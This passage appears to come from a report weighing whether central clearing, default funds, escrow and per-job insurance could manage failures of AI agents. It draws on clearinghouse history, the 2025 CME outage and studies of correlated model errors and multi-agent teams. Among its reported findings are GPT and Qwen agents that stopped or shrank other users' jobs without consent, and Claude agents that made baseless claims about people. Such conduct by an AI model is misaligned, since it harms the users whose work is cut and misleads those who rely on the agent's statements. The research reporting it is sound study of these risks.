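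A better auction might still have reduced the loss. Some clearinghouses penalize members that should bid but don't by using their shares of the fund before the shares of members that did. This can't create buyers where none exist, so a hub also needs to charge for a position's size before it becomes too large to sell.

### Who watches whom

Loss sharing reduces each participant's reason to watch the others. In the $100 million example, suppose one participant could cut the shared loss by $1 million by spending $200,000 to investigate the firm that later fails. It would save only $100,000, a tenth of the benefit, so it wouldn't investigate. A large creditor in a pairwise market might save most of the $1 million.

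Pirrong adds that members often know more about their own risks than the hub does. A dealer with a good model can spot contracts for which the hub requires too little margin and clear more of them there. The dealer's finances may also have worsened in ways that outsiders can't see, while clearinghouses typically require the same margin on the same position from strong and weak firms. The problem is worse if clearing is optional. An operator that has just switched its coding agents to a cheap, unreliable model would know about the switch before the hub did, and could clear its riskiest jobs while keeping the safe ones outside.

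The hub has less reason to catch up. A trading firm that builds a better risk model can profit from it directly, whereas a clearinghouse that does the same mainly benefits its members as a group. It may also take years to tell whether a clearinghouse monitored its members well, because a poorly monitored firm might never fail.

Pirrong acknowledges that shared monitoring avoids duplicated work. If 11 participants all assess each other, they make 110 assessments, while a hub needs only 11. Pirrong thinks that for large dealers in complex derivatives, the better information from many assessments can outweigh the cost of duplication. The balance is probably different for small agent operators. Nobody will examine a stranger's accounts before buying a $1,500 bug fix, so even modest checks by a hub would add to the monitoring instead of replacing something better.

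But a hub can do those checks badly. Nasdaq Clearing reviewed its members' finances once a year, using their latest annual reports. Before late 2018, it did not review each year whether they had the staff and systems to manage their risks. Aas was the only private individual among the members, and the others could learn only indirectly from the clearing rules that individuals could join. The members who later paid for his losses had little chance to judge the risk themselves.

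Loss sharing can also shift losses from people outside the hub to its members. In one of Pirrong's examples, without a hub, a dealer's failure leaves other dealers with 4,000 contracts to replace and the dealers' customers with 10,000. With a hub, the surviving dealers must replace the failed dealer's whole net position of 10,000 contracts, because they now protect the customers too. This insurance is valuable to customers, who may need the payment most when the dealer fails. But it also spreads the effects of the failure to dealers that had little or no business with the failed firm.

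### The hub's own stake

A hub that sets margin too low may win business and earn more fees, while others bear most of the resulting losses. Nasdaq Clearing paid about 6% of the loss beyond Aas's collateral. European rules required it to commit capital equal to a quarter of its regulatory minimum, or SEK 129 million. It had set aside SEK 145 million across its services, including SEK 70 million for commodities.

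Nobody has shown that Nasdaq kept margins low to attract business. BIS calls the reasons unclear, though it cites a suggestion that competition sometimes influences margin. At the FIA conference, Chris Perkins of Citigroup said some clearinghouses had cut initial margin by double-digit percentages in a year. He represented a bank that pays into default funds and would like clearinghouses to take more of the risk, but the worry about competition is reasonable.

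How much members pay depends on the position of the hub's capital in the waterfall as well as the amount. Nasdaq Clearing had another SEK 200 million, about €19 million, that could be used only after the members' commodity fund ran out, and the loss never reached it. If this money had been used before the fund, the members' initial bill would have been about €88 million instead of €107 million. After the default, Nasdaq Clearing put an extra SEK 200 million ahead of the fund for 90 days, and in December it extended the arrangement until further notice (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018).

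Clearinghouse executives object that too much of this capital would make their business unworkable. Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing said that putting up 10% of the default fund in the first line would cost his firm two years of profits. Terry Duffy of the CME Group warned of moral hazard, meaning that participants might take more risk if the exchange stood first in line to pay. Duffy's objection seems weaker, since a failed participant still loses its own margin and fund share before the hub pays anything. More hub capital could make the surviving participants less watchful, but the hub sets the margin, so it makes sense to give the hub the stronger incentive.

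### Winners and losers from loss sharing

Hubs usually divide losses among participants in proportion to their fund contributions, which tend to follow margin. This favours participants whose purchases and sales nearly cancel. Suppose a large platform has bought 100 equal contracts and sold 95, while a supplier has sold 20 and bought none. If margin depends on the net position, the platform posts margin on five contracts and the supplier on 20. The supplier then pays four times as much as the platform towards a shared loss, although the platform has traded almost ten times as many contracts.

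Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman (2019), in *Pitfalls of Central Clearing in the Presence of Systematic Risk*, modelled this effect in a market where a common factor affects all prices. They compared each trader's expected losses with and without a hub, including the trader's share of others' defaults. Dealers with nearly balanced positions gained the most from clearing. Traders with one-sided positions often did worse with the hub, and the gap widened in extreme markets. In a crash, for instance, clearing could help traders who had bet one way and harm those who had bet the other.

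In more than 80% of the market conditions in the calibrated model, clearing with loss sharing did not reduce anyone's risk. This is less serious than it sounds, because loss sharing is a form of insurance, which usually costs money in ordinary years and pays out in bad ones. More seriously, someone was worse off in every market condition, even when one hub cleared everything. A later version, *Loss Sharing in Central Clearinghouses* (2024), finds that other sharing rules could even out the benefits, but that hubs may prefer the current rules because those bring in more fees.

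A clearing layer for agents could have the same bias. Platforms that buy work and resell it would have nearly balanced positions, while specialised suppliers mostly sell. If suppliers had to pay for other participants' failures in proportion to their one-sided positions, many would have good reason to stay out, leaving fewer participants to share the next loss.

### Insuring each job instead

An insurer can take on the risk of a single job for a fee, so losses don't have to go through a shared fund and the customer sees what the risk costs. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) applies this to work by AI agents in its Agentic Risk Standard, which treats a job differently depending on whether the agent needs control of the customer's money before anyone can check the result.

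For a slide deck or a report, the standard uses only escrow, and an evaluator decides whether the fee goes to the agent's side or back to the customer. The customer can still lose time, but the fee is safe.

Escrow isn't enough if an agent has to handle money. In the paper's example, a user, Andy, wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee goes into escrow, but Andy has to hand over the $10 before the exchange. An underwriter (here, a firm that insures the job) assesses the risk, asks Andy for a 20-cent premium and requires $1 of collateral from the agent's side. If the $10 is lost in a covered failure, the collateral is used first and the underwriter pays the rest, up to the policy's limit. If either side refuses the terms, a human has to accept the full risk before the job can go ahead.

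This is a short waterfall for one job, with no contribution from other customers or agents. Hua and colleagues tested it in a simulation with the following rules:

collateral = s(p) × M

premium = p × (1 − s(p)) × M × (1 + λ)

Here M is the money the agent handles, and p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance that it will be lost. The function s(p) rises smoothly from near 0 for safe jobs towards 1 for risky ones, and λ is an extra charge for costs and profit. For a $1,000 job with a 15% chance of failure, one of the paper's collateral schedules sets s(p) at about 0.38, so the agent's side posts $378 in collateral. The underwriter has $622 at risk and charges 15% of that, about $93, before any extra charge. More collateral lowers the premium, but the simulation assumes that providers refuse more often when they have to post more.

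Hua and colleagues ran 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, which was not meant to match real-world rates. With no extra charge (λ = 0) and perfect estimates of the risk, customers chose insurance for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61% compared with a market without underwriting. When the extra charge equalled the basic premium (λ = 1), they chose it for only 12.6% of jobs, and losses fell by 24%. The underwriter ended with a balance of −1,412 at λ = 0, which the paper counts as insolvency, and 3,419 at λ = 0.1. It stayed solvent at every higher charge.

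Under these rules, the premium at λ = 0 equals the underwriter's expected payout, so the underwriter should break even on average. Its final balance of −1,412 is small next to the roughly 560,000 that the 5,000 jobs would involve, and another random draw could have ended in profit. The insolvency illustrates why an insurer needs a margin for bad luck, but it doesn't establish how large that margin should be.

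The simulation also leaves premiums out of customers' losses. A customer who pays a $93 premium and receives full compensation counts as having lost nothing. The 61% therefore measures protection against sudden losses, and customers' total costs fell by less.

The most worrying result comes from an underwriter that recognises no risk, so it estimates p as zero and charges no premium. Customers chose its cover for 82% of jobs, and its balance fell to −67,483, a deficit of about 80% of the expected losses if all 5,000 jobs went ahead. Customers' losses fell furthest, by up to 91%, when the underwriter missed risks. But the simulated underwriter kept paying claims after it ran out of money, which a real one couldn't do. Popular, cheap insurance can therefore be a sign that an insurer is heading for failure.

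Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is harder than moving the money. Real insurers have the same difficulty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that ordinary policies currently cover much of the risk from agents without pricing it, though more insurers are starting to exclude it. The report considers dedicated AI cover with limits in the billions achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and pricing. It also warns that dependence on a few model developers could cause many claims at once, which would hurt an insurer as badly as it would a default fund.

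### What "default" would mean for an agent

Non-payment is the simplest case. If an operator can't pay for the data its agents bought, a hub can treat the operator much like a failed clearing member, since a known firm owes a sum of money.

Faulty work differs from a default because the operator may still be solvent. If 5% of $1,500 jobs fail and each failure costs the client the full price, the expected loss is $75 per job. A hub that treated every faulty module as a default would constantly draw on the shared fund. A refund from escrow, or an insurance premium of a little over $75 per job, suits these frequent losses better. This would leave the fund for rare cases, such as a faulty module that causes more damage than its operator and insurer can pay for.

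An operator might also abandon an identity on purpose. Suppose it has built a good record, clients pay in advance, and it has 40 jobs open at $1,500 each. It could keep the $60,000 and forfeit $20,000 of collateral. If a new identity costs almost nothing, the operator's main reason to stay is the future profit from its reputation. Escrow removes most of the temptation because the operator can't collect the money until the work passes. A hub could instead demand more collateral from newcomers, but that would also burden honest ones.

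Creditors could pursue Aas's estate because they knew who he was, but they would have no such recourse against the owner of an anonymous wallet. Identities that are easy to create would also undermine cover two, since an operator with 100 identities could look like 100 small participants in a stress test. The hub would need to verify who operates each agent and test all of an operator's agents together, as clearinghouses do with companies in the same group.

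### Half-finished work and lasting harm

A hub can't close out unfinished work the way LCH.Clearnet closed out Lehman's swaps. No contract reliably gains value when a particular software job runs late, so the hub can't hedge the job while it looks for a replacement, and the client's losses may grow every day. Whoever takes over a half-written module also has to read the code, work out what is missing and get access to the client's systems, which the client may refuse to give a stranger.

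Construction performance bonds are a closer precedent. They commit an outside firm to pay if a contractor fails, and some let that firm arrange for someone else to finish the building. Suppose Acme's coding agent disappears halfway through the $1,500 bug fix and an urgent replacement costs $2,500. The escrowed fee and the $500 of collateral cover $2,000, leaving $500 for an insurer or the shared fund to pay. A hub could reduce that gap by signing up replacement agents in advance and requiring regular copies of the work. LCH.Clearnet spent 36 hours trying to get Lehman's records, which is a good reason to store those copies outside the operator's control.

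Some harms have no agreed price. Hua and colleagues mention defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm, and leave finding measures that a contract could use to future research. If an agent publishes a clinic's patient records, a fund can pay for legal costs and compensation, but it can't make the records private again. Collateral is a weak deterrent here, because the operator can't lose more money than it has.

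*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests special arrangements for the most extreme cases, including the collapse of critical infrastructure. These arrangements include a mutual insurer owned by leading AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government backstops. They could help pay for recovery, but they wouldn't undo the harm. A hub that clears work with patient records would do better to limit which records an agent can open and to require a person's approval before any record leaves the clinic.

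## Whether AI agents fail together and whether a hub spreads their errors

AI agents may fail together, because thousands of operators can run their agents on the same model, and a fault in that model would affect all of them at once. A default fund that can pay for two failures is enough if participants fail rarely and for unrelated reasons, but it may not be enough for a shared fault. Because everyone's work passes through the hub, it could stop some of these faults, but its own mistakes could also reach everyone.

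### A hundred agents and a fund for two

Suppose a hub clears for 100 agents, each with a different operator. Each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, every failure costs the same, and the default fund can pay for two. The table shows how the fund does under three causes of failure. In the middle row, each agent has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own, and a fault that takes down all 100 has a 0.1% chance of occurring.

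| Cause of failures | Average failures per month | Chance that losses exceed the fund | Average shortfall per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated faults | 1 | 7.9% | 0.10 failures |
| Mostly unrelated faults, rarely a shared one | 1 | 6.3% | 0.18 failures |
| One shared fault | 1 | 1.0% | 0.98 failures |

If all failures come from one shared fault, the fund pays nothing in 99 months out of 100. In the other month, all 100 agents fail and the fund covers two of them. The fund runs out least often in this case, so if the hub tracked only how often its fund ran out, the most dangerous arrangement would look like the safest.

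A bigger fund hardly helps against a shared fault. Doubling the fund to cover four failures cuts the average shortfall to 0.004 for unrelated faults, but lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.96 for a shared fault. Even a rare shared fault can cause much of the shortfall. In the middle row, it causes a tenth of the failures but more than half of the shortfall.

### How often models make the same mistake

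The best measurements of how often models make the same errors come from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

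Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more if the models came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Errors also overlapped more if both models were accurate, even when they had different developers and architectures. If that pattern has held, today's stronger models may share more of their mistakes than the ones in the study. An operator can't always tell from the developers' names which models share mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

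Overlap like this weakens any panel of AI judges, including the kind that RAILS can use to rule on an agent's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. A hub that adds more AI judges could therefore produce worse rulings than its best judge alone.

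A default fund's risk depends on the chance that many models go wrong at once. These percentages don't measure that chance because they start from cases where models have already gone wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring it. All 37 models in its test missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, or about 1.3%. If the models had been right half the time and made unrelated errors, the expected number would have been practically zero. Some of the 160 may have had a wrong answer key, and others were probably very hard. But a fund has to pay whether 37 agents fail because of a shared flaw or because the job was too hard for all of them.

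The kinds of errors agents make on exams lead to simultaneous losses only if many contracts involve the same kind of job at the same time. A change in tax rules or a faulty update to a popular software package could cause this. If the difficult jobs are spread over a year, the bad work arrives steadily in small amounts, which escrow and insurance can handle.

Agents can also interfere with each other when none of them has made a factual mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on Gemini averaged 5.5 jobs when all nine agents had the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each had a different number. The total share of requests going to one of the options barely changed, so the gain came from agents in the same group choosing differently. Another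 model, Haiku, chose the same option whatever the number. A hub could easily give each agent a different number, but it would have to test whether this worked on the models its participants use.

### Why a larger hub doesn't dilute a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the mathematics of loan portfolios to groups of agents. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board. They write the loss from agent k as

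Lₖ = aₖ × J + ξₖ

Here J is a shock common to all agents, such as a bad model update, and aₖ is how strongly it affects agent k. The last term, ξₖ, is the agent's own bad luck, unrelated to anyone else's. The shock has size M with probability p and is zero otherwise.

To measure risk, they take the average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst 5%. Call that share w, and suppose that aₖ averages 1 and p is no larger than w. As the number of agents grows, the loss per agent in those worst cases approaches

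M × p/w + μ

where μ is the average of ξₖ. In the example where one fault causes every failure, M is one failure per agent, p is 1% and μ is zero. In the worst 5% of months, an average of 1%/5% = 20% of the agents therefore fail, and this stays at 20% however many agents join. With unrelated faults, the same measure is about 3.4% for 100 agents and 1.2% for 10,000. Growth makes a hub safer against unrelated faults but does nothing about shared ones.

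A hub could limit the share of its cleared work that runs on any one AI model. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, halving the share of agents exposed to the shock halves the shared part of the loss. For irreversible harm, they find that this part falls only if fewer agents are exposed or the agents lose the ability to cause the harm. Detection doesn't reduce it because they assume that review can't stop an irreversible action. The measured overlap between AI models suggests that a limit would achieve less than the formula implies, since agents on different models can still make the same mistakes.

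Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative. Nobody has estimated p for a real group of agents, although a hub would need it to size its fund.

### How a fault travels

Agents can also fail one after another, when one passes bad work to the next. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a branching ratio:

β = c × q

where c is the average number of links each agent has to other agents, and q is the chance that a fault crosses a link. Below β = 1, a fault causes less than one further fault on average and the chain dies out. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of all agents, where S = 1 − e^(−βS).

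If each agent has links to four others and a fault crosses a link 20% of the time, β is 0.8 and a fault affects about five agents on average, including the first. At 50% per link, β is 2 and an outbreak can reach 80% of all agents. Splitting the agents into four unconnected groups would limit that outbreak to 20% of all agents if it started in only one group.

This network has random links and no centre. Suppose instead that 100 agents link only to a hub, still with a 20% chance of passing on a fault at each step. A fault in one agent has a one-in-five chance of reaching the hub, which then passes it to about 20 others. On average, a fault still affects about five agents, but now it either stays with one agent or hits roughly 21. If the hub catches three-quarters of the faults that would otherwise reach it, the average falls to about two. These checks don't stop a fault that starts inside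 the hub, which reaches about 20 agents directly, or all 100 if they have to accept the hub's rulings.

Agents that run on different models and belong to separate groups may still fail together if they copy each other. Nagaraj and Lee add a term to each agent's loss equal to λ times the average loss of the others, which multiplies the group's average loss by 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 the average loss doubles. The multiplier alone makes losses larger but not more synchronised. But if agents copy each other more under stress, so that λ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the multiplier jumps from 1.25 to 5 for everyone at the same time, even if no two agents run on the same model. A hub that announces tighter terms to all its participants could cause such a jump. Separate hubs with separate announcements would reduce this danger but would also reduce netting.

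### What a coordinator catches

The most cited evidence that a central hub limits the spread of errors comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, with comparable computing budgets. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. In their main result, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central orchestrator.

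| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Failure rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents debating as peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator plus peer contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The amplification figures use logs of the agents' activity to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't measure how often teams fail. The last column is calculated from the average completion rates and shows far smaller differences. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

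The independent agents also had nobody checking their work, since a program pasted their answers together. The experiment is therefore better evidence about checking than about centralisation. Agents who debated as peers completed slightly more tasks than those under an orchestrator, but the orchestrated agents made fewer errors of some kinds. They left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 11.2% for peer debate and 24.1% for independent agents. An orchestrator raised performance by 80.8% in financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, but halved it in a planning game, where each step depended on the last. The orchestrated system also needed nearly four times as many reasoning turns as a single agent.

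*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets out when a checking hub should help. Suppose a job has n parts, each goes wrong independently with probability p, and the hub catches a share d of the errors. The chance that at least one error survives is then

1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))ⁿ

If a job has ten parts, each with a 1% error rate, it fails 9.6% of the time without a hub and 2.5% of the time with a hub that catches three-quarters of the errors. This calculation assumes that errors are unrelated and that the detection rate is constant. If the hub's checker runs on the same model as the workers, the detection rate could be close to zero for the mistakes they all make. Kim, Garg and colleagues found something like this when they used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared wrong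 answers as correct.

Agreement among agents can be equally misleading. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports an experiment that planted an error in the instructions of a team's first agent and counted how many other agents adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error spread step by step. In the paper's model, an agent becomes more likely to accept a false claim when several other agents repeat it. If each repetition had a 20% chance of convincing the agent, three would convince it 49% of the time, even if all three came from the same source. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this conformity bias and lists it among six ways that agent teams inside a single organisation can fail. The other five are monoculture, unreliable agents setting off chains of errors, poor communication, wrong assumptions about other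 agents, and conflicting goals.

A central orchestrator avoids some of these loops but creates a bottleneck, as Kim, Gu and colleagues point out. If it misreads a client's request, every delegate may work from the same misreading without seeing the original. In their web research results, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, across all three model families. That makes the risk look less serious, but the result reflects average ability and doesn't show how far a single bad instruction would spread.

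### Eight coders and a sepsis classifier

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result for central coordination. They asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

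A single agent did this job, and so did a team of one manager and eight coders. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders had no direct contact with each other, so the team was already organized around a hub. With Mythos Preview, the most capable Claude model in the test, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a team safer or less safe.

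The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one of the coders safety lead, with the power to change any file. Across the five models, together these changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone 15. Having the manager review each coder's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to focus on safety, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

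The researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the danger to patients and tried to fix it. Once they accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The team did worse largely because agents kept to their own parts and nobody took charge of the whole. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. All the models were versions of Claude. The safer programs cost more to use, so the results show which trade-off a team chose rather than how competent it was.

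This is a useful warning for a clearing layer that judges one contract at a time. Eight suppliers could each deliver a module that passes its contract, and the hub would pay all eight, even if the finished product was dangerous. Someone would need to test the combined product. The experiment suggests that this needn't be the hub, because the safety lead was an ordinary team member whom the manager had given the task and the authority.

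### One agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) makes the strongest case for a central coordinator. The researchers tested 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for something scarce. They usually ran each scenario 20 times with one coordinator serving everybody and 20 times with a separate agent for each person, where the agents could message each other. The coordinator did better in all four settings. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where it shows the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without leaving anyone else stranded.

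| What people shared | One coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| A queue for software releases | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the computing test, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to 16 agents. Adding a team lead that directed the others and ranked jobs by value solved this. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they all knew the manager's order of priority. The clinic's agents needed only clearer instructions, such as not to offer urgent patients a place on a waiting list instead of an appointment.

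In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. The request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but often the agent hadn't received it in time. When the researchers reran failed cases, giving one lead agent sole control of checkout worked no better than a plain rerun. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases, against 45.5% for a plain rerun. That block is central infrastructure, but it doesn't need a central agent to make decisions.

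Much of the coordinator's advantage came from deciding whose job should go first, which a clearing layer doesn't normally do. *Worse Together* is therefore better evidence for a central allocator of scarce resources than for a clearing hub. It would apply more directly if the hub also rationed something, such as human reviewers' time.

### From one owner to rival firms

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have, which offers a way to judge how far these experiments apply elsewhere. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, but none can control the whole. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

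The experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues had singular governance, whereas a hub between rival firms would be federated. *Worse Together* comes closer to the federated case because each agent served a different person with different goals. Still, the researchers configured every agent and could let only a lead agent use the tools that changed other people's jobs.

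The fixes that need the least access should transfer best to rival firms. These firms could accept a published safety specification, or a rule that no agent may commit before reading its messages, without opening their systems to each other. A safety lead with permission to edit any file would be much harder to accept, since a firm is unlikely to let an outside agent rewrite its code. A coordinator that reads everyone's requests would also learn each firm's budget and deadlines while serving its competitors.

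Users in the computing test also described truthfully how important their jobs were, whereas rivals would have good reason to exaggerate. A coordinator that ranked jobs by stated importance would reward them for it. Some agents behaved badly even without commercial rivalry. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. In more than half of the personal-assistant runs with Claude models, at least one agent made a claim about a person that it had no basis for. AI judges identified both kinds of behaviour, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check those judgements against human ones.

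The experiments were also small, with between a handful and about 50 agents at a time, and their results are mostly averages over separate runs. A coordinator's mistake in one run doesn't affect the others, whereas a faulty rule in a hub affects every contract it covers. Good average results are therefore little evidence of how bad a hub's worst failures would be.

Suppose a hub's checks halve each agent's own failure rate, from 1% to 0.5% a month, but there is a 0.1% chance each month that a faulty rule at the hub makes all 100 agents fail. The average number of failures a month falls from 1 to 0.6, but the average shortfall in the fund for two failures rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11. To keep the shortfall from rising, such hub-wide failures would have to happen no more than about once in 1,100 months.

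Few institutions could promise that, but a hub can limit how many agents each mistake affects. If it tests each new rule on ten agents first and catches any fault at that stage, a faulty rule causes ten failures instead of 100, and the average shortfall drops to about 0.02.

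## What happens when the hub stops or is corrupted

A hub can harm its participants even when all of them are solvent and its rules are sound. It may stop working, as every computer system sometimes does. It may keep running but give wrong answers, such as marking good work as faulty. Or someone may take control of it and use it for their own ends. Participants would notice within minutes if the hub stopped, but corruption could go unnoticed for months while they kept using it.

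### Four hours a year

If a hub is down 0.05% of the time, nobody can clear anything for about 4.4 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose instead that ten independent services, each just as reliable, replace it and each serves a tenth of the participants.

| Time per year | One hub | Ten services |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant has no service | 4.4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| At least a tenth of participants have no service | 4.4 hours | 43.7 hours |
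| At least a fifth have no service | 4.4 hours | 6 minutes |
| Nobody has service | 4.4 hours | practically none |

The average participant loses the same amount of time with one hub as with ten separate services. But when one of the ten services fails, nine-tenths of the participants can carry on and may be able to take over some of the urgent work, which nobody can do when the hub fails.

A job that needs several of the ten services is more likely to hit an outage than a quick job that needs only the hub. If a job passes through five services in turn, the chance that at least one is down when the job needs it is 1 − 0.9995⁵, or about 0.25%, compared with 0.05% for the quick job using the hub. The hub's advantage shrinks for slow jobs. If a job calls on the hub five times over a week, each call could hit a different outage, and the risk is again close to 0.25%.

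The table also assumes that the services fail independently, which they won't if they rent computers from the same company. If outages at a shared supplier caused a fifth of each service's downtime, all ten would be down together for about 53 minutes a year.

The effect of the 4.4 hours of downtime also depends on how they are distributed. Just over fifty interruptions of five minutes would barely affect a bug fix due in 24 hours, but a single long outage could use up most of the time a client has to inspect the work and object. The formal guarantee in RAILS doesn't cover availability, so a contract would need its own rule for outages. A sensible rule would pause deadlines and appeal periods while the hub is down. Otherwise, a payment could become final before the client had a real chance to challenge it.

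### The night CME stopped

CME Group runs the largest American futures exchanges and a clearinghouse for them. At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on Thanksgiving Day, November 27, 2025, it told clients in a one-line email that its futures and options markets had halted. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that trading in gold, oil, interest rates and much else stopped for about ten hours. CME Direct, one of CME's trading platforms, stayed offline for most of Friday.

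The outage began with the cooling system at CME's main data centre in Aurora, Illinois. CME had sold the building to CyrusOne in 2016 and rented space in it. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors hadn't followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse. The temperature inside passed 38°C.

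Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, notes that data centre operators aim for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The overnight outage in Aurora lasted longer than the total downtime this target allows in a century.

CME had a backup site near New York. CME Group's *2025 CME FIA Test Script* (2025), written for an industry exercise a few months earlier, included a scenario in which the trading and clearing systems at the main data centre fail and CME redirects customers to the backup. On the night, CME chose not to switch because the information it had suggested the outage would be short. Carrier Management adds that CME couldn't move trading across seamlessly and that the recovery plan was complex.

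Waiting can be reasonable at first, even though this decision looks bad in hindsight. Suppose that switching takes three hours, and that the main site has a 90% chance of coming back within one hour and a 10% chance of staying down for ten. An operator that waits for the main site has an average outage of 1.9 hours, compared with three hours if it switches at once. But if the site is still down after two hours, it will stay down for another eight, and switching would shorten that to three. An operator that always waits two hours and then switches has an average outage of 1.4 hours. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a hub should decide in advance when to switch, because throughout an outage somebody is likely to believe that the repair is nearly finished.

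The CME outage mainly stopped trading. The Malaysian exchange Bursa Malaysia, whose derivatives trade on CME's Globex platform, said that trading remained halted all day while settlement continued as normal (Basar, 2025, *CME Outage is ‘True Black Swan’*). This is good evidence that settlement can continue when trading fails, but weaker evidence about CME's own clearing, because Bursa Malaysia has its own clearinghouse.

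The halt affected the firms that clear trades for others. Clancy (2025), in *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*, linked it to the concentration of risk in big central counterparties. *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems* reported that some currency dealers relied on CME's futures prices to set their own, and that at least one withdrew its quotes altogether. Thomas Texier, head of clearing at the broker Marex, said "there just aren't many alternative venues for the main products".

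CyrusOne has since added cooling equipment and put more engineers on site in cold weather. CME scheduled a practice switch to the backup for 24 October 2026 and invited all trading firms. CME Group's *CME Globex Disaster Recovery Testing for the FIA Industry Exercise* (2026) required firms to connect from outside Aurora. This condition is useful because many traders keep their computers in or near the Aurora building for speed, and a backup exchange helps little if its customers can't reach it. CME Group's *2026 CME Clearing FIA Test Script* (2026) put the clearing system in its backup environment for the same three-hour test.

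In February 2025, a hardware problem caused an outage at T2S, the European Central Bank's platform for settling securities trades, according to The TRADE's *CME Group markets remain halted*. If a hub for agents had a similar outage after promising to pay sellers, stopping new contracts wouldn't help the people waiting for money.

### When the hub's supplier fails

A hub that judges work with an AI model also depends on whoever runs the model. On 24 August 2026, requests to Anthropic's Claude models failed more often than usual for two hours and 46 minutes, according to the company's incident report, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The incident affected the Claude website, the coding tool Claude Code, the work assistant Claude Cowork, and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the models. Anthropic reported finding the cause about 40 minutes after the trouble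 began and resolved the incident that morning.

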